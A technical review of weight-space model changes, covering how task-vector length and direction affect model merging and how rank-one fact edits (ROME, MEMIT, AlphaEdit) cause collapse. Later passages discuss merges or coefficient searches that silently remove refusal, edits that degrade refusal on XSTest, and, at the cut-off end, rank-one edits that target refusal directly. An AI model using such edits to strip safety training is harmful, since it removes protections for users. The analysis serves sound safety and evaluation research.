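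The toxicity comparison may not be like for like, because Damirchi and colleagues took baseline scores from an earlier paper, so the whole vector and the unique part may come from different training runs. Which part counts as unique also depends on which other models are available. The method compares only output directions, so two changes that push the same output in opposite ways count as sharing it. If a square change has full rank, as ordinary fine-tuning nearly does, UUᵀ is the identity matrix, and that change excludes no direction from the shared part. The decomposition therefore makes most sense for low-rank changes such as LoRA's. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen directions from the toxic vector, and scaling up the rest, would show how much of the improvement depends on identifying the right ones.

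## Combining task vectors of unequal length

We can correct the length of a single task vector by changing λ. But when we add several task vectors with a shared λ, their relative lengths affect the direction of the sum. For example, the average of (10, 0) and (0, 1) is (5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.995 with the long vector and only about 0.1 with the short one. If we first divide each vector by its length, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.71 with both.

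The average still contains half of each vector, so the low cosine overstates how much of the short vector is lost. To first order, a change τ alters the output for an input by τ · J, where J is the gradient for that input. If J is (0, 1), adding the long vector doesn't change the output. If J is tilted by 5.7°, to (0.1, 0.995), the long vector adds 1.0 to the output and the short one adds 0.995, so about half of the total comes from a vector unrelated to the task. The long vector has this effect because its length multiplies its small overlap with J.

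### One long vector among eight

Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, tested how one long task vector affects the merging of several fine-tuned models into one. They fine-tuned CLIP on the eight image tasks from the original work on task arithmetic, then repeated the training at ten times the learning rate, which made the task vectors five to seven times as long. They merged one long vector with seven ordinary ones, repeating the merge with each task's vector as the long one. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for five of the seven merging methods they tried on ViT-B/32.

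| Merging method | Similar lengths | One long vector | After DisTaC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 70.4 | 63.6 | 70.0 |
| TIES-Merging | 74.0 | 59.1 | 73.1 |
| TSV-M | 83.3 | 72.2 | 82.9 |
| Iso-CTS | 81.0 | 78.1 | 80.3 |
| WUDI-Merging | 85.5 | 49.2 | 84.4 |

TIES-Merging keeps only the largest entries of each task vector, then drops those whose sign differs from that of the sum. TSV-M makes the singular vectors of different tasks orthogonal, Iso-CTS evens out the singular values of the merged change, and WUDI-Merging optimises the merged vector to reduce interference. All seven methods did worse with one long vector. Yoshida and colleagues report a loss of up to 14%, but their full results include larger drops, especially for WUDI-Merging. There was one exception on the larger ViT-L/14, where Iso-CTS scored 90.4% with similar lengths and 90.8% with one long vector.

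They explain the damage with a proposition about two perpendicular task vectors. If δ = ‖τ₁‖/‖τ₂‖, then:

cos(τ₁ + τ₂, τ₂) = 1/√(1 + δ²)

cos(τ₁ + τ₂, τ₁) = δ/√(1 + δ²)

If τ₁ and τ₂ are orthogonal and δ = ‖τ₁‖/‖τ₂‖, then by Pythagoras's theorem their sum has length ‖τ₂‖√(1 + δ²). Its dot products with τ₂ and τ₁ are ‖τ₂‖² and ‖τ₁‖², so when τ₂ is six times as long as τ₁, the cosines are 0.99 and 0.16. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the merged model behaves like the model with the long vector and loses the ability to do the other task, because to first order the direction of the merged vector alone determines how the output changes.

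The geometry is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. τ · J depends on length as well as direction, and the short vector's contribution to it stays the same whatever other vectors we add. Low cosines are also normal in merges that work. Eight perpendicular vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 0.35 with their sum. If one becomes six times as long, the cosine for each of the others falls to 0.15.

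Magnified overlaps and the effects of curvature, which grow faster than length, are more plausible causes. The shared coefficient probably contributes too. Yoshida and colleagues tuned one λ for all eight vectors, so lowering it to limit the damage from the long vector would also have weakened the other seven.

### Shortening a vector by distillation

DisTaC shortens the long vector before the merge. It scales the vector down to the average length of the others, which may reduce the model's accuracy on the task, and then restores the accuracy by distillation, which trains one model to match another's outputs. The teacher is the original fine-tuned model, and the student is the model with the shortened vector. Both are given the same unlabelled images from the task, and a penalty keeps the student's weights close to their starting values. After 500 training steps, the student was about as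 accurate as its teacher, and its task vector was only about 10% longer than the target.

With this treatment, most merges came within about a point of their original accuracy. Recovery was less consistent on the three language models tested. When Yoshida and colleagues merged versions of Llama-2-7B trained on four text-classification tasks, one long vector cut task arithmetic's score from 75.9 to 55.3, and DisTaC brought it back to 75.0. TIES-Merging fell from 58.3 to 40.6 and recovered only to 44.0.

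Scaling down without distillation helped only slightly, which Yoshida and colleagues attribute to the accuracy that the shortened model loses on its own task. They also report that task vectors keep their accuracy over a broad range of coefficients below 1, but a vector six times too long needs a coefficient of about 0.17, which may lie outside that range. DisTaC's success shows that much of the original length was unnecessary, since a far shorter change could produce nearly the same behaviour. It does not show that length alone caused the problem, because distillation also changes the vector's direction.

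They advise shrinking long vectors rather than stretching short ones. When they multiplied single task vectors by 3, the resulting models did worse than the pretrained model on all eight tasks.

Label smoothing, a common training technique that makes a model less confident in its answers, damaged most merges even more than differences in length did. When all eight models had been trained with it, task arithmetic fell to 51.0%.

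### Why equal length need not mean equal effect

If unequal lengths cause the trouble, an obvious remedy is to make them equal. de Jorge, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Task Alignment*, tried this on four vision tasks that differ far more than the CLIP tasks: labelling the parts of a scene, estimating depth, reconstructing human bodies in 3D and working out a camera's position. The task vectors differed greatly in length, and their average pointed mostly towards the longest. When the researchers merged subsets of the tasks, the pair with the shortest and most similar vectors did best. Adding the body-reconstruction task always made the results worse, though that task may simply be harder to combine with the others.

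De Jorge and colleagues' method, NormAvg, rescales every task vector to the length of the shortest, one layer at a time, and then averages them. It scored 0.878 relative to the separate fine-tuned models, compared with 0.877 for plain averaging and 0.886 for task arithmetic. They concluded that simply rescaling task vectors does not seem to be an effective strategy.

This is not quite a fair test of equal lengths, because task arithmetic had a tuned coefficient and NormAvg had none. The best λ for task arithmetic here was 0.4, whereas plain averaging of four vectors is equivalent to λ = 0.25. Equalised vectors might also have done better with a tuned overall scale.

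A more basic reason to doubt the remedy is that two task vectors of equal length can change a layer's output by different amounts, because one lines up better with the gradients for the input (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *MAGIC*). If the gradients are equally large, but one vector has a cosine of 0.5 with them and the other has 0.05, the effects differ by a factor of ten.

Equalising the lengths of task vectors can therefore create an imbalance as well as remove one. In Yoshida and colleagues' experiment, the extra length came from a higher learning rate, and distillation could remove most of it. But with four very different tasks, some of the extra length may be necessary, and shrinking a vector to a sixth of its length also cuts its first-order effect to a sixth.

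### Thirty times shorter and just as useful

The clearest evidence that a short task vector can matter comes from comparing two ways of training language models to solve mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce worked solutions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets the model write its own solutions and rewards those whose answers a program can confirm. *Decouple before Integration* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using models that others had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same collection of problems. The supervised task vector was about 30 times as long as the reinforcement-learning one. In most layers, the supervised vector's length was between 15 and 20, while the reinforcement-learning vector's stayed below 1.

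Yuan and colleagues warn against treating the shorter vector as less important, and cite earlier work showing that reinforcement-learning updates are nearly orthogonal to the pretrained weights. That is weak support, because most changes in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal to the weights. The test scores are much stronger evidence. Over six mathematics benchmarks, the base model averaged 19.0, the supervised model 44.1 and the reinforcement-learning model 45.5. The short reinforcement-learning vector therefore raised the score slightly more than the long supervised one, and was roughly 30 times as effective per unit of length.

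They also argue that the long vector overwhelms the short one in a merge, citing averages of 37.8 for TIES-Merging and 14.5 for DARE, which sets most entries of each task vector to zero. But adding the two vectors with coefficients of 1 beat both source models. It averaged 47.8 when they kept the largest 30% of each vector's entries and rescaled each vector to its original length, and about 0.9 points less when they kept every entry. If the two task vectors are perpendicular, the short one has a cosine of only about 0.03 with their sum, yet adding it to the supervised model still raised the average by nearly three points.

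When Yuan and colleagues replaced TIES-Merging's pruning step with their own, its average rose to 48.4. Their step restores the task vectors' original lengths, which leaves the 30-fold gap in place, so the gap can't be the main reason that TIES-Merging failed.

Yuan and colleagues also found that the two vectors had opposite signs in 44.9% of the weights, which they call severe interference. Unrelated vectors would have opposite signs in about half of the weights, so these two agree slightly more often than chance. When they kept only the largest tenth of each vector's entries, the proportion fell to 7.1% of the entries kept in the short vector. But it would fall to about 5% if the two sets of entries were unrelated, because only a tenth of the entries kept in the short vector would also be kept in the long one, and half of those would conflict.

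Using separate coefficients for the two vectors helped. The best pair found by a search on 64 unlabelled problems gave an average score of 49.3, compared with 48.5 for the best equal pair tried (1/√2 for each vector) and 48.2 for a model trained by the two methods in sequence.

### MAGIC: correcting the magnitude

Merging can also make the combined change too short. The average of eight perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of about 0.35. MAGIC corrects this after the merge by rescaling the combined change in each layer, without changing its direction within that layer.

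One version takes a few unlabelled inputs from each task and measures how much the specialised model's vector and the merged vector each change a layer's output. The correction is the average ratio of the two changes. Another version uses no data, only the lengths and angles of the task vectors. Li and colleagues found that enlarging the merged vector works badly in some layers, so MAGIC can only shrink it in the ten most sensitive layers and can only enlarge it in the others.

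For K perpendicular task vectors added with a shared λ, MAGIC's weight-based formula brings each vector's coefficient to 1/√K, whatever its length. The formula therefore does not even out the lengths, and a vector 30 times as long as another stays 30 times as long.

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on the eight CLIP tasks with ViT-B/32. Iso-C is a simpler version of Iso-CTS.

| Merging method | Uncorrected | Weights corrected | Outputs corrected | Both |
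|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 69.1 | 76.6 | – | 78.9 |
| TSV-M | 84.0 | 85.3 | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| Iso-C | 83.1 | 82.3 | 86.3 | 85.3 |
| Iso-CTS | 81.3 | 80.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 |

The weight-based version alone improved task arithmetic by 7.5 points. A better overall λ probably explains little of this gain, because Yoshida and colleagues tuned λ on the same tasks and reached only 70.4%. The gain more likely comes from treating layers differently. Correcting the weights alone made Iso-C and Iso-CTS perform worse. Li and colleagues found that in Iso-C, a correction based on weight lengths would shrink the change, while one based on layer outputs would enlarge it, so length misrepresented the change's effect.

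They also merged WizardMath with Meta's chat model, both versions of Llama-2-7B. The weight-based correction raised task arithmetic's average score on a mathematics test and an instruction-following test from 43.2 to 51.2. If the uncorrected merge used λ = 0.3, as in the image experiments, the correction would have more than doubled λ, to about 0.71. In that case, an ordinary search for λ might have produced most of the gain.

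### DC-Merge: preserving directions

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argue in *DC-Merge* (2026) that a merge preserves a task when it preserves the directions of the task vector's singular components. They tested this by perturbing task vectors made with LoRA on ViT-B/32. Randomly rotating the singular vectors lowered accuracy substantially, while redistributing the singular values hardly affected it. *From Coefficients to Directions* (2025) likewise calls directional alignment critical in both the weights and the features a model computes.

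DC-Merge starts with energy smoothing, which makes each task vector's singular values more equal so that a few large components don't dominate. Cover-space merging then builds one set of orthogonal directions that covers the singular vectors of all the tasks. It expresses every task vector in these directions, merges the results, deletes the terms that mix one task's directions with another's, and converts what remains back into ordinary weights.

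Smoothing contributed slightly more than the shared space, although Zhang and colleagues emphasise direction. On eight tasks, task arithmetic kept 61.7% of the separate models' accuracy. Smoothing alone added 7.4 points, the shared space alone added 6.4, and the two together added 12.1. Smoothing also added more with 12 and 16 tasks, and in all three comparisons based on TIES-Merging, but the difference was always a point or less.

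Smoothing changes a task vector's singular values but leaves its singular vectors alone. Each singular component therefore changes only in magnitude, while the matrix as a whole changes largely in direction. For example, replacing singular values of 3 and 1 with their average, 2, turns the matrix by about 27° and shortens it by about 11%. Like MAGIC, smoothing does little about one task vector being much longer than another, because it preserves the average of each vector's singular values.

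### Which correction contributes more?

On the CLIP tasks, methods that address direction seem to improve accuracy more than those that correct magnitude. In Li and colleagues' experiments, switching from task arithmetic to TSV-M raised accuracy by 14.9 points, while correcting magnitudes in task arithmetic raised it by 9.8. Correcting magnitudes added at most 1.3 points to TSV-M, which already handles interference between tasks. On Llama-2, task arithmetic with corrected magnitudes did better than TSV-M, averaging 51.2 against 48.9, but that result comes from one pair of models and may reflect a poor starting λ.

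*Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (2026) sets the direction and length of the merged change separately. It first chooses the direction, then sets the length to the average length of the original changes multiplied by 1 plus their average cosine similarity. Two perpendicular changes of lengths 10 and 1 would produce a merged change of length 5.5, so the longer one still largely determines the length.

### A short safety change merged with a long one

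Safety training could easily produce the shorter of two task vectors, particularly if it uses reinforcement learning and the other model had long supervised training. The mathematics results suggest that the shorter vector's effect can survive simple addition, even when the other vector is 30 times as long. But at that ratio, even a very small overlap can interfere. If the safety vector lines up perfectly with the gradient for refusal, a long vector only 1.9° away from a right angle to that gradient can cancel the safety vector's entire first-order effect.

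Rescaling both vectors to the same length would be a poor default. Shrinking the long one thirtyfold would probably remove most of the skill it adds, and stretching the safety vector thirtyfold would take it far beyond the range in which task vectors have worked. Giving each vector its own coefficient is safer, provided that the search for coefficients includes tests on harmful requests. A search that used only mathematics problems could select a pair that removes refusal, and the mathematics scores would not reveal the loss. Distilling the long change into a shorter one might also help, but the model would then need to be retested for refusal.

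Average scores can hide the loss of a single behaviour. If a merge preserves seven of eight tasks at 90% and reduces the eighth to zero, the average falls only to 79%. Li and colleagues' Llama-2 merge included a chat model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, but they tested only mathematics and instruction following. A merged model could have improved on both tests and stopped refusing harmful requests, and the scores would not have shown it.

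## Rank-one edits to stored facts

Task vectors come from training, but researchers can also calculate a weight change from a formula, which shows exactly what determines its direction and magnitude. The best-studied changes of this kind rewrite a single fact, such as changing the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris. One such edit usually works well, but thousands in a row can multiply the magnitude of a weight matrix and ruin the model. Direction matters at least as much as magnitude in this failure.

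### Keys and values

The standard method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, they gave it 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the vectors for the subject's name. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored internal states one at a time. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the model seemed to account for most of this recovery.

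ROME therefore edits one feed-forward matrix W, the "down" matrix of a middle layer, and treats it as a memory. An input k to the matrix is a key that stands for the subject, and the output Wk is a value that carries what the model recalls about the subject. Meng and colleagues compute the key for the Space Needle by running the name through the model after 50 short random texts and averaging the resulting inputs to W. They then use gradient descent to find a new value v, an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones. ROME computes both vectors before it changes any weights.

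### Deriving the edit

The new matrix has to satisfy W′k = v, so the change must satisfy ΔWk = v − Wk. Many changes do. ROME picks the one that disturbs the outputs for ordinary keys the least, measured by the average of ‖ΔWx‖² over keys x from Wikipedia text. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over those keys. If d is one row of ΔW and e is the matching entry of v − Wk, the task is to minimise dᵀCd subject to d · k = e. At the minimum, the gradient 2Cd is a multiple of k, so d is a multiple of C⁻¹k. The constraint makes that multiple e/(kᵀC⁻¹k). Stacking the rows gives:

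ΔW = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The row vector (C⁻¹k)ᵀ sets the input direction, which determines how much the edit changes the output for each key. The column vector v − Wk sets the output direction. The length of the edit is ‖v − Wk‖ ‖C⁻¹k‖ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), which reduces to ‖v − Wk‖/‖k‖ when C is the identity. The edit has no scaling coefficient to tune, because only one length gives exactly W′k = v.

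For example, let W and C both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, with k = (1, 0) and v = (1, 2). The old output is Wk = (1, 0), so v − Wk = (0, 2), and the change to W has length 2, with a single non-zero entry, 2, in the bottom left corner. The output for any other fact's key shifts by (0, 2) times that key's overlap with k. The key (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6, so its output shifts by (0, 1.2), while a key at right angles to k, such as (0, 1), gives the same output as before.

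C matters when ordinary keys vary more along some directions than others. Suppose that k = (1, 1) and that C has 1 and 9 on its diagonal, so that ordinary keys are typically three times as large along the second axis. ROME's edit then responds to the two axes with coefficients (0.9, 0.1), whereas with C as the identity they would be (0.5, 0.5). This makes the edit 28% longer, but its direction makes the average squared disturbance to ordinary outputs 64% lower.

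### How well single edits work

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, to test such edits. An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. For neighbouring subjects, such as other buildings in Seattle, the true answer should stay more probable. Because each test compares two answers, a model that has broken down completely scores about 50%. The table shows results in per cent for GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights.

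| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Limiting the size of the weight change in fine-tuning protected neighbouring facts, but the new fact then often failed to carry over to paraphrases. ROME did as well as limited fine-tuning on neighbouring facts and better than unlimited fine-tuning on paraphrases. Its advantage probably comes from choosing a suitable input direction, though the comparison doesn't hold the size of the changes fixed.

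A ROME edit changes less than what people usually mean by a fact. For example, "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Fifteen volunteers found text from ROME-edited models more consistent with the new fact, but somewhat less fluent, than text from models edited by limited fine-tuning.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extended ROME to many facts at once. The method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and handles about a hundred times as many facts as earlier methods. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new output to be exactly v, while MEMIT only penalises the squared distance from v and balances this against disturbance to ordinary keys. If λ is the weight on that disturbance, the solution for one fact in one layer becomes:

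ΔW = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (λ + kᵀC⁻¹k)

This edit has the same direction as ROME's but is shorter. In the 2 × 2 example with λ = 1, the output for k moves halfway, to (1, 1), and the spillover onto (0.6, 0.8) is also halved. With many facts in a batch, their keys interact and the direction changes too.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) takes a sample of keys for knowledge to preserve and confines every edit to their null space, the input directions in which these keys have almost no component. If x is one of the preserved keys, ΔWx is zero however long ΔW is. The method also adds a penalty for disturbing earlier edits. Like the matrix C in ROME, the restriction makes edits longer. For example, if the preserved key is (0, 1) and the new key is (0.6, 0.8), the edit can respond only to the first coordinate, so it has to be 1.67 times as long as an unrestricted edit to produce the same output.

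AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the sampled keys in the edited layer. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) made 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. The score on neighbouring subjects fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, close to the original paper's figure. The neighbours' keys evidently overlap with the directions that AlphaEdit allows edits to change.

### Single edits that disable a model

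A single ROME edit can break a model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) edited GPT-J to say that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. After the edit, the model could no longer write coherent text, and its scores on three standard tests fell almost to chance. They also found such collapses in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, each after an edit to a single fact from CounterFact.

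The usual check for specificity, called the locality check, tests whether an unrelated fact has survived an edit, and it can miss a collapse in the model's overall performance. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. The edited model passed the check, but its perplexity was 6,275 and it scored 54.6% on PIQA, a two-choice test of practical reasoning where guessing gives 50%. A model edited to move Vanderbilt University to Toronto failed the check, but its perplexity was 68 and it scored 70.8% on PIQA. Yang and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity after every edit because it tracks performance on other tasks and takes little time.

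Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, noticed that the disabling edits had unusually large norms and formed a separate cluster. They found nothing in ROME's mathematics to explain this, and traced the problem to its published code. ROME averages the key over random prefixes, but the code used the averaged key in some places and the key for the bare prompt in others. If k̄ is the averaged key and k₀ is the bare one, the code computed:

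ΔW = (v − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k₀)

The correct denominator, k̄ᵀC⁻¹k̄, uses the same key twice, so it is always positive. The mixed denominator can come close to zero if the two keys point in different enough directions, and dividing by a tiny number would explain the huge norms. For example, let C be the identity, k̄ = (1, 0) and k₀ = (0.05, 1). The mixed denominator is 0.05 instead of 1, which makes the edit twenty times as long for the same v − Wk₀. The output for the bare prompt is still exactly right, but the output for the averaged key moves twenty times too far.

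r-ROME, a version of ROME that uses the averaged key throughout, made the update norms orders of magnitude smaller. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, the original code scored 62.4% on the edited prompts and 52.1% on neighbouring prompts, little better than chance. r-ROME scored 97.9% and 59.5%. Both versions use the same input direction, so a disabling edit differs from its repaired version mainly in magnitude, and to some extent in output direction. This is the clearest case of excessive magnitude among the failures of fact editing.

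Long sequences of edits still did harm after the repair. When r-ROME made the same 5,000 edits on separate copies of the model, the score for neighbours was 80.6%, so making them in sequence lowered it by a further 21 points. The norms of successive edits also kept rising, though smoothly.

### How edited matrices grow

Making edits in sequence tests whether each one survives those that follow. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited GPT-J one fact at a time and found that ROME forgot almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT. The error in ROME's code, which nobody had yet found, may explain part of that gap. The score for neighbouring facts declined continuously under both methods.

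The norms of the edited matrices also grow. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B in batches of 100. The edited matrices reached more than 10 times their original norm under MEMIT and twice under AlphaEdit. The norm rose with every update they recorded.

They argue that this growth helps the edits succeed and then ruins the model. A layer with larger weights contributes a larger share of the residual stream. In the original model, the feed-forward output of layer 8 made up about 1% of the total length of all the contributions. Its share rose to 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT, and the edited layers together reached 85% after MEMIT. New facts written into those layers, and any errors written with them, can then override the contributions of the other layers.

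To test this, they added a term to MEMIT's objective that penalizes the distance between the edited and original matrices. On Llama3-8B, the penalty raised the combined score for edited prompts, paraphrases and neighbours from 50.1 to 71.9. Their full method, ENCORE, also stops the search for v once the new answer is the most probable one, and it scored 73.7. This is good evidence that limiting growth helps, but the penalty also changes the direction of each edit, because it adds a multiple of the identity to the matrix that the formula inverts. The penalty helped AlphaEdit much less, which suggests that the growth of the norm is not the whole problem.

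*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports far larger growth in GPT-J. Over 10,000 MEMIT edits, the norm of one edited matrix rose from 105.51 to 20,946.66, about 199 times its original value, while the sum of the absolute values of its entries grew only 5.7-fold. If every weight had grown in proportion, both numbers would have risen by the same factor, so a small share of the weights must account for most of the growth, which was concentrated in a few directions.

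### Why the growth can be exponential

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, derive the growth from ROME's formula. Take C as the identity, which makes the algebra shorter and leads to the same kind of result. The squared norm of a matrix is the sum of the squared lengths of its outputs for any set of perpendicular unit inputs. Choose a set that includes k/‖k‖. The edit changes the output for that input from Wk/‖k‖ to v/‖k‖ and leaves the outputs for the others alone, so:

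‖W′‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v‖² − ‖Wk‖²)/‖k‖²

In the 2 × 2 example, ‖W‖² is 2, ‖v‖² is 5 and ‖Wk‖² is 1, so ‖W′‖² is 6. The norm of the matrix increases whenever the new value v is longer than the old value Wk, whatever their directions.

Exponential growth needs a further ingredient, which Liu and colleagues take from measurements. During sequences of MEMIT edits, the length of the keys hardly varied, so 1/‖k‖² was roughly a constant K. The average squared lengths of the new and old values both rose in a straight line with ‖W‖²:

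average ‖v‖² ≈ s₁‖W‖² + b₁

average ‖Wk‖² ≈ s₀‖W‖² + b₀

The slope s₁ for new values was steeper than the slope s₀ for old ones. Substituting both lines into the formula for ‖W′‖² gives, on average:

‖Wₙ‖² ≈ R‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + K(b₁ − b₀), where R = 1 + K(s₁ − s₀)

Since R is greater than 1, every edit multiplies the squared norm by the same factor and adds a constant. Writing α for (b₁ − b₀)/(s₁ − s₀), the result after n edits is:

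‖Wₙ‖² ≈ Rⁿ‖W₀‖² + α(Rⁿ − 1)

Suppose α is zero and R is 1.002. The norm then grows by 0.1% per edit, reaching 2.7 times its original value after 1,000 edits and about 148 times after 5,000.

The old value is Wk, so it grows with W, but the new value grows faster. If every edit added a correction of fixed length at right angles to the old value, the two slopes would be equal, the squared norm would rise by a constant amount, and the norm would grow only as the square root of n. MEMIT limits the correction to a multiple of the length of the hidden state, the vector that the layer works on. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) gives this multiple as 0.75 for GPT-J. If earlier edits have lengthened the hidden state, the limit rises with it.

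The straight lines fit the range that Liu and colleagues observed and may not continue beyond it. In the GPT-J matrix that Zhang and colleagues measured, the norm rose 53-fold over the first 2,000 edits but less than fourfold over the next 8,000. If it had kept growing exponentially at the early rate, it would have risen more than 400 million-fold over all 10,000 edits. The feedback probably drives the early growth and weakens once the model has broken down.

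### Anchoring the length of the value

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose Norm-Anchor Scaling, which takes one line of code. They make 1,000 trial edits on the original model and record the typical length τ of the new values. During the real sequence of edits, they rescale every new value to length τ before writing it into the matrix. This sets s₁ to zero, so R becomes 1 − Ks₀. That value was between 0 and 1 in their measurements, so the squared norm settles towards a fixed level instead of growing.

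Rescaling v keeps its direction but changes the direction of the weight change. In the 2 × 2 example with τ = 1, the new value becomes (0.45, 0.89) instead of (1, 2), and the output shift becomes (−0.55, 0.89) instead of (0, 2), a turn of about 32°. Anchoring therefore removes part of the old value as well as weakening the new one. The norm of the whole matrix stays the same because the old value also had length 1.

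Anchoring doesn't seem to weaken single edits. On 1,000 separate edits to Llama3-8B, MEMIT succeeded 98.2% of the time with or without anchoring, and its score on paraphrases rose from 80.3% to 82.1% with it. The exact value of τ hardly matters. With AlphaEdit as the base method, varying τ between 4.64 and 5.95 changed the combined score after 4,000 edits by less than a point.

Changing the order of the edits gives more direct evidence about length. In the usual order, MEMIT's combined score after 300 edits was 85.9. It was 51.5 when Liu and colleagues started with the edits that had the largest norms on the original model. With anchoring, the score was 90.6 in the usual order and 90.9 with the largest edits first. The two orders put different facts into the first 300, so the large edits may also have been harder in other ways, but anchoring their length was enough to remove the difference.

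### Protecting the main directions

Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage from editing to the direction of the changes. They rebuilt Llama3-8B's feed-forward matrices from only the largest singular components, which made up the top 5% of the sum of singular values. The rebuilt matrices recovered about 63% of the model's performance on four language tasks. They then divided the components into ten groups with equal sums of singular values and added random changes of the same length to the input directions of each group. Changes to the top two groups damaged the model severely, while changes to the bottom three had little effect.

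The changes were equal in length, so the difference must come from their directions. But the bottom groups contain many more directions, because their singular values are small, so a change of the same length is spread more thinly there. The experiment therefore does not separate the importance of a direction from how concentrated the change is.

They also tracked Llama3-8B through 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. Performance held at first, deteriorated rapidly after round 10 and was almost gone by round 20, when the main singular directions were nearly at right angles to the original ones. A broader measure of the main subspace dropped sharply only after about round 15, later than performance did. These results are consistent with directional damage causing the decline, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

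Their method, REVIVE, filters each edit before applying it. If uᵢ and vⱼ are the output and input singular directions of the original matrix, any change can be written as:

ΔW = Σ aᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

REVIVE protects the top k singular directions, where k is the smallest number for which the top k singular values add up to at least a chosen share of the total. It then sets aᵢⱼ to zero whenever i or j is among the top k, so the remaining update neither reads from the protected input directions nor writes to the protected output directions. REVIVE computes these directions from the weights alone, whereas AlphaEdit bases its protected directions on a sample of keys.

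The table shows results on Llama3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits, in per cent.

| Method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.0 | 9.4 | 89.7 |
| MEMIT | 62.3 | 55.0 | 48.1 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.6 | 84.6 | 62.2 |

Models edited with REVIVE kept 86% of their general language performance on average, while plain MEMIT reduced it almost to zero after 3,000 edits. REVIVE does not limit length, but the GPT-J matrix that had grown to a length of 20,946.66 reached only 163.47 with it. Deleting components shortens each edit, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. Many keys probably share the main input directions, so an edit that responds to those directions also lengthens the values that later edits start from. Blocking those directions would then interrupt the feedback that Liu and colleagues describe.

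### Is collapse a failure of length or direction?

Liu and colleagues came close to separating the two by adding the anchor to methods with and without directional protection. They made CounterFact edits one at a time and recorded when the combined score fell to 60 or below.

| Method | Added protection | Edits before collapse, Llama3-8B | Edits before collapse, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | None | 400 | 1,600 |
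| MEMIT with anchoring | Length | 1,500 | 3,200 |
| AlphaEdit | Direction | 4,000 | 17,000 |
| AlphaEdit with anchoring | Both | None in 20,877 | None in 20,877 |

Protecting direction allowed about ten times as many edits before collapse in both models, while anchoring length allowed MEMIT two to four times as many. With both, neither model collapsed. Collapse therefore seems to involve changes in both direction and length, with direction contributing more. The comparison is imperfect because AlphaEdit also penalises interference with earlier edits. Liu and colleagues also state that they set C to the identity in their sequential experiments, which would remove MEMIT's allowance for common keys and make it collapse sooner.

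Past a certain point, the distinction between growth and rotation disappears. If the edits to the GPT-J matrix were roughly perpendicular to the original weights, a 199-fold increase in norm means that the matrix turned by about 89.7°, and the original weights would account for only 0.003% of its squared length. The largest singular directions of such a matrix are inevitably those of the edits, so growth in length alone can produce the rotation that Zhang and colleagues observed. Direction also affects length, because edits aimed at heavily used inputs add to the growth. None of the remedies tests the effect of length alone, which would mean keeping the same sequence of edits and dividing the final matrix by its growth factor. If the model recovered, length would be the cause of the damage, but recovery seems unlikely after growth as extreme as GPT-J's because the original weights would also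 shrink 199-fold.

An edited model can avoid collapse and still lose specificity. After the full CounterFact sequence on Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit with anchoring scored 98.0% on the edited facts but only 60.4% on neighbouring ones, down from 89.8%. MEMIT with REVIVE had a similar score on neighbouring facts. A broken model would score about 50%, so many facts that nobody meant to edit had changed.

Editing can also damage safety training. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit was stable up to 3,000 edits and worse after about 5,000. They tested the edited models on XSTest, which contains unsafe requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Large numbers of factual edits unrelated to refusal had measurably degraded the models' refusal behaviour.

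## Rank-one edits to refusal

Factual edits can weaken refusal by accident, but a rank-one edit can also target refusal directly. This edit needs only an output direction, whereas ROME needs both an input and an output direction, because the weights already contain the input direction that matches the refusal output.

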